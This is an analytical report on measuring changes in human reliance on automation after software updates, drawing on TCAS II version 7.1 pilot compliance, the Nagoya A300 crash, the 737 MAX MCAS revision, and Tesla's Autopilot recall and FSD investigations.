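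Exposure data need to be checked as carefully as crash counts. Tesla's figures for manual driving with active safety features show only about 35% as many miles in the fourth quarter as in the third, in both 2024 and 2025. Drivers are unlikely to have cut their mileage by two-thirds two years running, so the fourth-quarter totals are probably incomplete. The highway shares may still be accurate, but dividing a complete crash count by those miles would give a rate nearly three times too high. Plotting total miles by month quickly reveals this kind of error.

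### From a crash rate to a claim about reliance

A change in the crash rate that remains after these checks shows that the new version and its drivers together are safer or more dangerous than before. The crash rate is the product of how often drivers need to step in and how often they then fail to, so the analyst needs separate data on how often they need to step in to learn anything about how often they fail.

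The manufacturer could estimate how often drivers need to step in by running recorded drives through both versions in simulation. Suppose they need to step in half as often with the new version, while the crash rate ratio is 0.70, as before. The share of needed interventions that drivers miss has then changed by a factor of 0.70/0.50 = 1.4, a 40% increase. With only 30 and 21 crashes, the 95% interval for that factor is 0.80 to 2.4, even if the simulation is perfectly accurate. Before calling this a decline in supervision, the analyst also has to check that the remaining occasions aren't harder to handle.

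Attention data can support the claim with far more events than crash data. An update can change when the car warns the driver, as the 2023 recall did, so the analyst should apply one rule to the raw camera data from both versions, such as counting every glance away from the road longer than three seconds. If these glances become more common on the same roads and in the same traffic, drivers are leaving the car unwatched more than before.

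The share of miles driven with the system on, for each type of road, measures a different kind of reliance, which is how often drivers choose to use the system at all. Suppose that share rises from 20% to 35% on city streets after an update. If the simulated drives show that the car now handles city streets much better, the increase may be reasonable. If they show an improvement only on highways, drivers are relying on the car more where it hasn't improved. If long glances also became more common on those streets, that would be good evidence of growing over-reliance, even without any crashes.

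## What aviation records show after version changes

The collision avoidance system TCAS II is a good test case for these methods. Its update from version 7.0 to 7.1 changed only one thing pilots could notice, an instruction they hear when another aircraft gets too close, and radar can record how they respond.

TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time to closest approach. When that time falls below a threshold, typically 25 to 30 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Pilots have to follow the advisory even if it contradicts the air traffic controller, and under the standard they have five seconds to start the manoeuvre.

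### From "adjust" to "level off"

Under version 7.0, the most common advisory in Europe was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant slowing the climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute, but pilots had to read the direction and the figure from an instrument. *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012), a bulletin from the European air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL, reports as many as 23 cases a year in which pilots increased their vertical speed instead.

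A pilot who correctly obeyed an advisory to slow a climb to 500 feet per minute might still pass through the assigned altitude and trigger a new advisory in the aircraft above.

EUROCONTROL's training presentation *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) calls the wrong-way responses "unintentional". That is plausible, because a pilot who distrusted the advisory would be more likely to ignore it than to climb faster towards the other aircraft. A coder should therefore record these cases as misunderstood instructions rather than under-trust.

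Version 7.1 replaced the earlier instruction with "Level off, level off", which always means reaching 0 feet per minute immediately, not at the next assigned altitude. According to an FAA booklet, the change was meant to make it clearer that the pilot must reduce vertical speed. New aircraft flying in the European Union had to have version 7.1 from March 2012, and existing aircraft by December 2015.

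The update also changed how the system reverses advisories, which pilots could not see. Version 7.0 sometimes failed to reverse its advice when one aircraft followed its advisory and the other moved the same way, as happened before the collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Version 7.1 detects that the other aircraft isn't complying and reverses the advisory for the one that is. EUROCONTROL counted up to seven such failures a year. FlightGlobal, citing an analysis done before the mandate, reported eight further occurrences in five years, all with severe losses of separation. The two counts may cover different periods and use different definitions.

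The United States contributed little to these counts. Chludzinski (2009) writes in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* that national monitoring of TCAS there stopped after version 7.0 was introduced. American records from those years could therefore contain few reports of the problem even if American pilots made the same mistake as often as pilots elsewhere.

### Simulated pilots who never misunderstand

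MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested TCAS version 7.1 for the FAA before airlines could install it. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) generated 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of American air traffic and ran them with the old and new versions. Their main measure was the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it.

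| Encounter | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots follow their advisories | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| One pilot ignores the advisory | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% |

Version 7.1 was slightly safer in all three rows. But the simulated pilots either responded exactly as the standard assumes or did nothing. None responded to "adjust" by climbing faster, so the simulation could not test the main benefit of the new wording.

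The table also shows how much pilots' responses affect the risk. If one pilot ignores the advisory in 20% of encounters and both respond in the rest, the risk ratio for version 7.0 is 0.8 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 9.85 = 3.26%. With the same pilot behavior, version 7.1 lowers it to 3.19%. If the share of encounters with an unresponsive pilot then rises to 21%, the ratio is 3.27%, so an increase of one percentage point cancels the whole benefit of the new logic, at least the benefit that the simulation could measure.

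Pilots are more likely to respond to collision avoidance advisories in some encounters than in others. Londner and Moss warn in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that simulations ignoring this can underestimate the risk in encounters where a response is unlikely.

Chludzinski examined about 8.4 million encounters that FAA engineers had designed to test TCAS under extreme conditions. The new "Level off" advisory prevented near collisions in 60 encounters and caused near collisions in 17 others. In many of the 60, one pilot was ignoring TCAS. "Level off" is stricter than most of the old instructions, so the software could detect sooner that the pilot wasn't obeying and redirect the other aircraft.

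The share of advisories affected by the new wording also depended on where the aircraft flew. Espindle and colleagues estimated that it would be about 3.7% in Boston's airspace. In Europe, "adjust" advisories made up as many as two-thirds of the total, although some of those already required a level-off. If one in ten pilots had responded the wrong way to the affected Boston advisories and the update had eliminated all of those errors, the overall compliance rate would have risen by less than 0.4 percentage points, which an analyst would hardly notice.

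### The radar study

The largest published set of results comes from European radar. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, used twelve months of recordings covering over nine million flight hours. They found 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but could not score 144 of them because the radar messages omitted the vertical speeds those advisories prohibited.

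The first method compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory with the speed the advisory requires. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of the 1,032 scored advisories, responded too weakly to 24%, flew opposite to 34% and responded too strongly to the rest.

These figures make many pilots look worse than they were. An aircraft might be climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, roughly the average vertical speed when these level-off advisories began. The standard gives the pilot five seconds to react and then calls for an acceleration of 0.25 g, which changes vertical speed by 483 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds, a pilot who does exactly this is still climbing at 2,100 − 3 × 483 ≈ 650 feet per minute. The advisory requires level flight, so the first method can count this response as opposite.

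The second method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the pilot could have reached by then, with a tolerance of 300 feet per minute. In this example, a pilot who had slowed the climb to about 950 feet per minute would count as following the advisory. A response counts as opposite only if the pilot changed vertical speed in the wrong direction. The two methods give very different results for the same advisories.

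| Advisory | Number | Followed, first method | Opposite, first method | Followed, second method | Opposite, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off, nearly always from a descent | 353 | 42% | 41% | 65% | Under 1% |
| Level off, nearly always from a climb | 406 | 44% | 42% | 61% | 0% |

For the two kinds of level-off together, the first method gives 315 opposite responses and the second gives one. The second method comes much closer to measuring the error that version 7.1 was meant to fix, in which pilots sped up when they should have slowed down, so on this evidence that error is now rare.

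Many pilots still responded late. Under the first method, 42% of level-offs from a climb counted as opposite after eight seconds, 22% after twelve and 14% after sixteen. A pilot responding by the standard would have levelled off from 2,100 feet per minute in a little over nine seconds, so the time needed to level off does not explain many of the later cases.

Radar timing adds uncertainty to both methods. The tracking system updates every four seconds and the advisory messages carry no time stamp, so an advisory may have begun up to four seconds before it appears in the data. In that case the pilot had more than eight seconds to respond, which makes compliance look better than it was. But the tracker also lags behind changes in vertical speed, which makes compliance look worse. The standard manoeuvre changes vertical speed by over 1,900 feet per minute in four seconds, so the errors could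 be large. Michalski and Drozdowski suggest that airborne recordings may be needed to decide which method is better.

### Why published compliance rates disagree

This one study can yield several compliance rates. *What's going on up there?*, a shorter account for the industry by Drozdowski and Michalski, uses the first method and reports that pilots ignored, under-flew or reversed 58% of advisories. Airbus cites a EUROCONTROL study, probably this one, for a failure rate of "more than 40%", which fits the second method. Counting any movement in the right direction as compliance would add the weak and excessive responses to the 55% who followed the advisory, for a rate of about 90%.

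An earlier study can therefore report far better compliance because it used an easier test. A fair comparison with the European figures requires rescoring both sets of data in the same way. The criterion can also change within an airline. *Assessment of Pilot Responses to RA*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, notes that the third edition of the industry's guidance, from January 2022, introduced a second way of scoring pilots' responses. An airline that switched methods that year could see its compliance rate jump even if its pilots' behavior stayed the same.

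Some older results were also poor. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that around Boston, pilots responded to climb advisories as promptly and strongly as TCAS's designers had assumed only about one time in eight, and maneuvered in the opposite direction about a quarter of the time. Version 7.1 didn't change the wording of the climb instruction, so poor compliance with it can't be a reaction to the new wording.

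### What a comparison of the versions would need

The 23 wrong-way responses a year under version 7.0 can't be used as a baseline for the single one in the radar study. The 23 is a maximum yearly count from recorded and reported events, with no total number of "adjust" advisories to divide it by, whereas the radar study searched every advisory in its data. If 1% of the old advisories had produced a wrong-way response, about eight would be expected in a sample of 759, and finding one would be good evidence of improvement. At an old rate of 0.3%, only about two would be expected, so finding one would be very weak evidence.

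The radar study can't supply the missing half of the comparison, because Michalski and Drozdowski assumed that every aircraft already had version 7.1. Neither their study nor the Lincoln Laboratory reports compare real pilots' responses to the two versions under similar conditions.

The years from 2012 to 2015 would suit a comparison, because both versions were flying in the same airspace. An analyst would need each aircraft's installation date from its operator, since flight plans did not have to state the TCAS version. The analyst could then apply the second scoring method to recordings from both groups. Even if the older messages lacked the exact target speed, they could show whether the aircraft sped up when it should have slowed down.

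Climb and descend advisories would make a useful comparison group. If responses to level-off advisories improved after installation but responses to climb and descend advisories did not, the new wording would be a more likely cause than a general campaign about obeying TCAS. The effect of the wording would still be hard to separate from the effect of training, because EUROCONTROL advised airlines to train crews on the new advisory before installing it.

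The analyst would also have to compare similar operators. By the second method, airline pilots followed 59% of advisories and business-jet pilots 40%. Suppose airline pilots flew 80% of the aircraft with one version and 50% of those with the other, and business-jet pilots flew the rest. The share of advisories followed would then differ by almost six percentage points between the versions, solely because of the mix of operators.

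An analyst would also need a large sample. To detect a fall in wrong-way responses from 2% of advisories to 1%, the formula used for crashes requires about 49 wrong-way responses on the old version, or some 2,450 advisories. At the rate in the radar study, collecting that many advisories would take about 29 million flight hours on each version.

### Distrust, confusion or a view of the other aircraft

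Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply, but their data do help to narrow down the reasons.

Above 29,000 feet, pilots followed only 14% of climb advisories, as measured by the first method. Michalski and Drozdowski conclude that the data contradict the usual explanation, which is that pilots who can see the other aircraft may decide they don't need to manoeuvre. That should happen mostly at low altitude, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together.

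Weak responses were common at every altitude, but opposite responses to climb advisories were more common below 10,000 feet (30%) than above (9%). Some of those pilots may have been looking at the other aircraft. But many aircraft at low altitude are descending to land, and the first method would count one that hadn't yet reversed its descent as an opposite response, so this pattern isn't good evidence for visual avoidance either.

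By the second method, 24 of the 38 aircraft (63%) that were in level flight when they received a climb or descend advisory made no detectable response, compared with 17% of aircraft already climbing or descending. A pilot cruising at an assigned altitude may doubt a sudden instruction to leave it, which would be under-trust. But military and other special flights also ignored advisories unusually often, and their crews may have come close to another aircraft on purpose.

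Pilots who level off late are reportedly waiting until they reach their assigned altitude, where they had planned to level off anyway. They may understand the instruction but consider it unnecessary. These delays are the most likely sign of under-trust in the radar data, although surprise or workload could also slow a pilot's response.

In close encounters with a level-off from a climb, pilots classed by the first method as following the advisory passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 615 feet (only six cases), compared with 872 feet for those classed as opposite (only seven). Most of the "opposite" pilots had responded late and then levelled off near their assigned altitude, about 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. A pilot who concluded from these gaps that waiting is safer would be relying on both crews to stop their climb or descent where they were supposed to.

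For climb and descend advisories, which usually require the pilot to leave the planned path, the gap was larger when the pilot followed the advisory. For climb advisories, it was 643 feet in the single case where the pilot followed and averaged 268 feet when the aircraft went the opposite way.

Lack of training is another explanation. *TCAS RA Survey*, also on SKYbrary, reports that in events where crews did not follow an advisory, about 5% of the pilots involved had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training covered the less common advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

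Crews who switch off the advisories usually do so for reasons other than distrust. In two weeks of data, 696 of 122,068 airline flights spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no instructions. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews selected the mode by mistake. On some aircraft the mode stayed on for days, which suggests a technical fault. A coder should record these cases as slips or faults unless a pilot has said otherwise.

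New equipment can also change compliance rates. Airbus describes one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews fly them. With the second, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, so radar would show a perfect response even if the pilot had only watched. Analysts should count these responses separately, because relying on the autopilot is a different behaviour from manually following a spoken advisory.

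### Nagoya and an update that had not been installed

An analyst who is wrong about which version an aircraft had can draw the opposite conclusion from an accident. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600, crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The first officer, who was flying by hand, had accidentally triggered go-around, the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the control column forward to keep descending.

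On that version of the software, pushing the control column forward did not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. Instead, the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, further and further towards nose-up. When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled.

The captain had told the first officer that he was in go-around mode, which should have solved a simple case of mode confusion but did not solve the problem here. The crew apparently did not understand how to leave the mode or what the autopilot would do if a pilot pushed against it. A coder could record a wrong belief about the automation's response, but the push itself is poor evidence of either over-trust or under-trust, because the first officer was resisting the autopilot while leaving it on.

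In June 1993, Airbus had issued a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. Pilots had fought the autopilot in similar earlier incidents. But Airbus recommended the change without making it compulsory, and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair. The accident aircraft did not have it. The French regulator made the modification mandatory after the crash.

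The Nagoya accident happened on the old software, and the new version would probably have made the pilot's push do roughly what he wanted. An analyst who used June 1993 as the changeover date would wrongly count it as an accident on the new software and might conclude that the modification didn't work.

Partly modified fleets create a further difficulty. A pilot may learn on one aircraft that a firm push disconnects the autopilot, then the next day fly another aircraft of the same type on which the same push is a mistake. Comparing whole airlines would miss this, so the analyst would need to know which aircraft each pilot had recently flown and which version each aircraft had.

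### How regulators decide what pilots must learn

Regulators have a formal method for deciding how much training such differences require. In the United States, the manufacturer lists how a new or modified aircraft differs from a base version in its systems, handling and procedures. An FAA Flight Standardization Board assesses the differences, using flight or simulator tests where necessary, and sets a minimum level of training.

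| Level | Typical minimum training |
|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or handout |
| B | Slides, video or a computer-based lesson |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces the relevant systems |
| D | Practice on a device that can also reproduce manoeuvres |
| E | A full flight simulator or the aircraft |

The board also sets levels for checking pilots and for how recently they must have flown each version. European regulators make similar assessments as part of their operational suitability data.

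These levels rate the knowledge and skill that a difference requires. They do not measure whether pilots will rely on the changed system too much or too little, though tests of pilots' performance could reveal some bad habits. The levels still help an analyst by showing what crews were supposed to know about a new version.

The assessment depends on the regulator knowing what has changed, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the worst example of what can happen otherwise.

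### The 737 MAX after its software revision

The MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The original version used one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set it off on two flights, and 346 people died.

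The FAA required only level B training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the 737 MAX, and that training did not cover MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about how MCAS worked. That group was responsible for the training decision.

The FAA approved revised software for the 737 MAX in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can move the stabiliser only as far as the pilot can counteract by pulling the column. The FAA also required MAX pilots to complete new ground lessons and a full flight simulator session, where they practised with MCAS and with a stabiliser that moved when it shouldn't.

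Before approving the training, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe tested it with airline crews of varied experience to see whether the crews could handle failures and use the revised procedures. Neither the FAA's directive on the software nor its training requirements include a measure of how much pilots trusted MCAS before or after the revision.

Airline flight data could hardly fill that gap, because pilots do not choose to engage MCAS and a normal passenger flight almost never reaches the conditions in which it acts. Researchers therefore have no everyday behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot on or obeying an advisory, from which to infer reliance. A pilot who distrusts MCAS could produce the same flight data as one who has never thought about it.

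The clearest action to measure is cutting off electric power to the stabiliser. If crews on the revised software did this more readily when there was no fault, it might suggest under-trust, but they had also just practised the procedure in a simulator. The MAX had been out of service for 20 months, and it returned during a pandemic in which many pilots had flown very little. A change in how crews handled the aircraft could have come from the software, the training or lack of practice, and flight data alone would not show which.

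## What driver-assistance records show after updates

In its Autopilot recall of December 2023 (23V-838), Tesla sent about two million American cars new software meant to keep drivers watching the road. The update was unusual because its main purpose was to change what drivers do. Tesla wrote in its filing, quoted in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". If crash records can show a change in reliance after any software update, they should show one after this recall.

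### Five changes and the failures behind them

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the update and the failure each addressed. The last column of the table gives one way each part could change the records even if drivers' trust in the car stayed the same.

| Failure | Change in the software | Possible effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion after a driver cancels the steering | Optional single-pull activation, with which the same nudge of the wheel also cancels cruise control | Fewer crashes among drivers who are just as confused |
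| Use of Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs | More warnings for the same behaviour |
| Drivers who stop paying attention as soon as they switch Autopilot on | Closer monitoring just after activation | More warnings early in each use |
| Drivers who disengage from the task | One-week suspension after three or five strikeouts | Fewer miles by inattentive drivers |
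| Alerts that are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) | Quicker responses from drivers who watch the road no more than before |

Single-pull activation matters most for the inadvertent override crashes. With the option on, a car slows noticeably when its driver cancels Autosteer, so the driver can tell that something has switched off. But the option was off by default in cars that received the update remotely. Owners could change the setting in a menu, even while driving, as NHTSA's testers found. A coder who finds an override crash in an updated car therefore needs to know whether the option was on.

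None of the five parts teaches drivers where Autopilot fails. A driver who has served a suspension may stop reading messages at the wheel but still believe the car would brake for a parked fire engine. Even complete success would mainly be evidence that drivers' reliance had changed, and they could still over-trust Autopilot as much as before.

NHTSA asked Tesla whether it had tested each change on people and whether it had predicted what percentage of crashes each would prevent. A prediction made before the release would be valuable to an analyst, who could check it against the crashes that followed.

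### Twenty crashes in updated cars

NHTSA opened a query (RQ24009) into the recall on 25 April 2024, less than five months after Tesla filed it. The agency had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and they fell into the same three categories as the 467 crashes from its earlier investigation.

| Crash type | Before the recall | In updated cars | Expected among 20 if the mix had not changed |
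|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Loss of traction | 145 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Inadvertent override | 111 | 5 | 4.8 |

The two mixes are almost identical, but the update may still have had an effect, since preventing half the crashes of each type would leave the mix unchanged. A change in one type would also be hard to detect among so few crashes. If the update had halved the override crashes and affected nothing else, there would still be about a one in eight chance of finding five or more override crashes among 20.

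The 20 crashes show that the update doesn't prevent every crash of these kinds. Judging whether it prevents some of them requires knowing how far the updated cars drove with Autopilot on, which NHTSA did not publish.

A rough calculation shows how much the update's apparent effect depends on when owners installed it. NHTSA found 68 frontal crashes in the year to August 2023, which is equivalent to about 25 in the 135 days between the recall and the query. If owners installed the update at a steady rate and 90% had it by the end, updated cars did about 45% of the driving, so about 11 frontal crashes would be expected in them if the update had no effect. NHTSA found nine, which is close to that. But if nearly all of those owners installed it in the first few days, the expected number is 23, and the update appears to have prevented 60% of frontal crashes in updated cars.

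NHTSA's count was also preliminary, and some reports may not have arrived yet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting, notes that Tesla filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. A crash in March 2024 that Tesla reported in August would be missing from the count of 20, so the apparent 60% fall is even less believable.

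Without mileage data, the analyst can still use loss-of-traction crashes as a baseline for frontal crashes, because none of the five parts dealt with slippery roads. There were 1.46 frontal crashes for each loss-of-traction crash before the recall and 1.5 after it, a ratio of 1.03. The 95% interval for that ratio, calculated from the four counts as before, is about 0.36 to 3.0, so frontal crashes could have fallen by nearly two-thirds or tripled relative to loss-of-traction crashes. The rate of loss-of-traction crashes may also have changed, because most of the period after the recall was winter and Tesla's separate update against hydroplaning could have reduced them.

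NHTSA's summary lists no deaths or injuries in the 20 crashes, but this isn't evidence that the update made crashes milder. NHTSA counted 13 fatal crashes among the 211 earlier frontal crashes. At that rate, nine frontal crashes would include no fatal crashes more than half the time.

### The comparison group disappears

Few cars remained without the update for long, which limits their use as a comparison group. The figures below come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), which covers 2,031,220 cars.

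| Date of report | Cars updated | Share | Cars remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| July 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| October 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| January 2026 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

At the earlier pace of 68 frontal crashes a year for the whole fleet, the 10% of cars remaining in May 2024 would have about seven in a year and fewer than two in three months, which is too few to estimate a crash rate.

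The 23,728 cars still waiting for the update at the end of 2025 would make a poor comparison group even if there were more of them, because some have probably been off the road for a long time. Tesla reported no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported in eight quarterly reports, which is hard to believe of a fleet this size over two years.

The best opportunity to compare cars with and without the update was in the first few months. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* (2023), cars with a cabin camera and recent Autopilot hardware received the update first, while older cars and those without a camera had to wait. Tesla chose this order, so owners who were waiting weren't necessarily people who put off updates. An analyst with monthly data could compare how crash rates changed in the two groups between December 2023 and the spring. The cars differed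 in age and equipment, but this would bias the result only if it also made their crash rates change differently over those months.

After the release, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that follows activation and the length of time over which the car judges attention. NHTSA doesn't specify whether the changes made the check stricter or more lenient. The quarterly reports would count a car as updated with either the original or the changed settings.

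The records from before the recall cover an even wider mix of software versions than those from after it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* defines the recalled component as all versions of Autosteer before the one with the remedy, which covers eight years of software. A before-and-after comparison should therefore use only the last version before the recall as its baseline, which leaves far fewer crashes to count.

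### Warnings with the camera covered

NHTSA also tested the update at its vehicle research centre. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Without the camera, Autopilot gauges attention only by the driver's hands on the wheel, so the result suggests that the update did not make this check start sooner. The result doesn't apply when the camera can see the driver.

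This result was unfavorable for the recall but could be useful for measurement. If the warning rule stayed the same in cars with a covered or missing camera, a change in their warnings per mile is more likely to reflect a change in driver behavior. The analyst would have to exclude the first minutes after activation and any driving near traffic lights, because the update did make the checks stricter in those situations. The test was preliminary, and a covered camera may not match a missing one, so it would be worth repeating the test on both kinds of car before using this method.

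Suppose cars gave 8 hands-on-wheel warnings per 100 miles of steady highway driving before the update and 6 after it. Fewer drivers could be letting go of the wheel for long periods, or they could be responding sooner. The rate could also fall because the drivers who collected the most warnings were suspended from using the system. To rule that out, the analyst can compare each car's warning rate before and after the update and check whether the fall remains among drivers who never came close to a suspension.

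### An unfinished query

Tesla has most of the data that would settle these questions, but the public can't see its answers to NHTSA's information request. Tesla sent the first answers on 1 July 2024 and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential, so there is no public version (*Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla*, 2024). That August, NHTSA gave Tesla extra time for some of the other answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024).

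The query was apparently still open in October 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists its opening in a timeline of the investigations but gives no result. It also reports that Tesla carried out the recall voluntarily without agreeing with NHTSA's analysis. On its recall page, Tesla told owners that their cars were safe to drive, though a driver who misused Autosteer might be more likely to crash. Tesla thus attributed the problem to drivers' conduct, while NHTSA had concluded that the design of the controls made that conduct foreseeable. The 20 crashes after the update are consistent with both positions.

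The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a similar query in November 2026 into 2,895 Waymo robotaxis because most of their violations around school buses happened after a software fix. The car in an earlier incident had no safety operator on board (NHTSA, 2025). When there is no driver, incidents after an update are evidence about the software rather than about anyone's trust in it.

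### Mountain View

Published recall records contain almost nothing about what drivers believed, but the file on an earlier Autopilot crash contains some evidence. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into the paved triangle where an exit splits from the highway. It hit the barrier at about 71 miles per hour, and its driver, Walter Huang, died. In its 2020 report, the NTSB concluded that the car steered out of its lane because of Autopilot's limitations, and that Huang didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot.

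Huang's family told investigators he had complained that Autopilot steered towards the same barrier, and data from the car confirmed that it had done so on earlier trips and that he had steered back. The NTSB's docket also describes a conversation in which Huang and a friend, another Model X owner, discussed how a software patch had affected Autopilot and made the car veer.

The logs are the strongest evidence here because they date from before the crash. The complaints are other people's recollections, and Huang's family later sued Tesla, but the logs support the complaints. The remark about the patch is weaker evidence because Huang may have been wrong to connect the car's behaviour with an update. For each software version, an analyst with the full logs could count how many times Huang drove past the barrier with Autopilot on, and how many of those times Autopilot steered towards it.

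A coder can confidently record over-reliance and a monitoring failure here. Over-trust is much harder to establish, even with so much evidence, because the complaints suggest that Huang did not trust Autopilot at this spot. He may have believed that a later update had fixed the problem. He may have trusted the car on the rest of the highway and lost track of where he was while looking at his phone. Or he may have been confident that he would look up in time, as he had before. The first explanation calls for better information about the update, and the second for an effective attention check.

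The coder should leave Huang's over-trust entry blank, or record it with low confidence and note the location. A general questionnaire would not have settled whether he over-trusted Autopilot either, because he could have truthfully rated it as reliable overall and unreliable at one exit.

### Full Self-Driving and looser attention checks

RQ24009 does not cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is also a Level 2 system. The recall made Autopilot's attention checks stricter, but Tesla relaxed one of them for FSD. Since 2024, according to Digital Trends, FSD has monitored drivers mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes. Version 12.4, released that year, stopped routinely prompting drivers to nudge the steering wheel as long as the camera detected that they were watching the road.

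Several records change meaning when an update makes the car check the driver's eyes instead of requiring hands on the wheel. Driving hands-free for ten minutes was a sign of over-reliance under the old rule, but it is much weaker evidence under the new one. Steering-wheel warnings will also fall sharply after such an update, even if drivers' trust hasn't changed.

According to Tesla's owner's manual, the camera monitoring does not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Warnings follow a different rule in those conditions than when the monitoring is active. The number of warnings could therefore differ between a version released in June and one released in December just because the nights are longer. It is safer to compare only trips on which the monitoring was active.

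Eye tracking also can't establish, in any software version, that a driver who looked ahead was supervising, although it can show that a driver was looking away. An interviewee in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* points out that a driver can have their eyes on the road and be "a million miles away".

Drivers also learn about a system from what its maker says. In December 2025, someone asked Elon Musk whether drivers could text while using FSD. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", although texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state. A driver who believed him might text more without noticing any improvement in the car.

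An analyst who found more phone use that winter would have to separate the effect of the remark from that of the software. The remark reached drivers on every version at about the same time, whereas a more lenient attention check reaches only the cars that install it. The remark or the news coverage of it is the more likely cause if phone use rose equally on old and new versions, and the software is more likely if phone use rose only on the new version. The comparison requires camera data from both groups, with the same rule for what counts as looking at a phone.

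Evidence that some drivers sleep while using Tesla's systems comes largely from videos. Digital Trends reports that a congressman cited 43 of them, and that in July 2026 someone filmed a driver in British Columbia, wearing large sunglasses, who seemed to be asleep at about 100 kilometres per hour. Such videos show that Tesla's driver monitoring can fail badly, but not whether it fails more often on newer versions, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers went unfilmed and the number of people using FSD has changed. Tesla halved the subscription price to $99 a month in April 2024, which probably brought in drivers with little experience of the system.

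### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into FSD driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. NHTSA wants to know whether drivers had enough warning or time to step in, which a coder also needs to know before recording over-reliance.

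In some of these incidents, the car stopped at a red light and then moved off. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² and the first lane of crossing traffic is 5 metres away, a driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds stops the car within 3 metres. If the driver waits 2.5 seconds, the car has already travelled more than 6 metres and is in the lane. A two-second look at a message would therefore be enough to cause a crash that an attentive driver could prevent.

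A car that approaches a red light without slowing is harder to supervise. At 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second), a comfortable stop at 3 m/s² has to begin 67 metres before the line. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 59 metres to stop. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake normally therefore has only 8 metres, or 0.4 seconds, to decide that it won't. A well-calibrated driver who doubts the car at red lights would brake early and sometimes needlessly. One who has seen it stop correctly hundreds of times would probably wait, and coding that as over-reliance would be harsh unless the driver had some reason to expect a failure.

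Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A repeated failure at a known place is much easier to study than crashes scattered across the country. If Tesla shared the logs, an analyst could compare how often the car ran that light, and how early drivers braked, before and after the fix. Drivers who kept braking early at Joppa long after the car had become reliable there would be under-relying on it, though they may not know about the fix.

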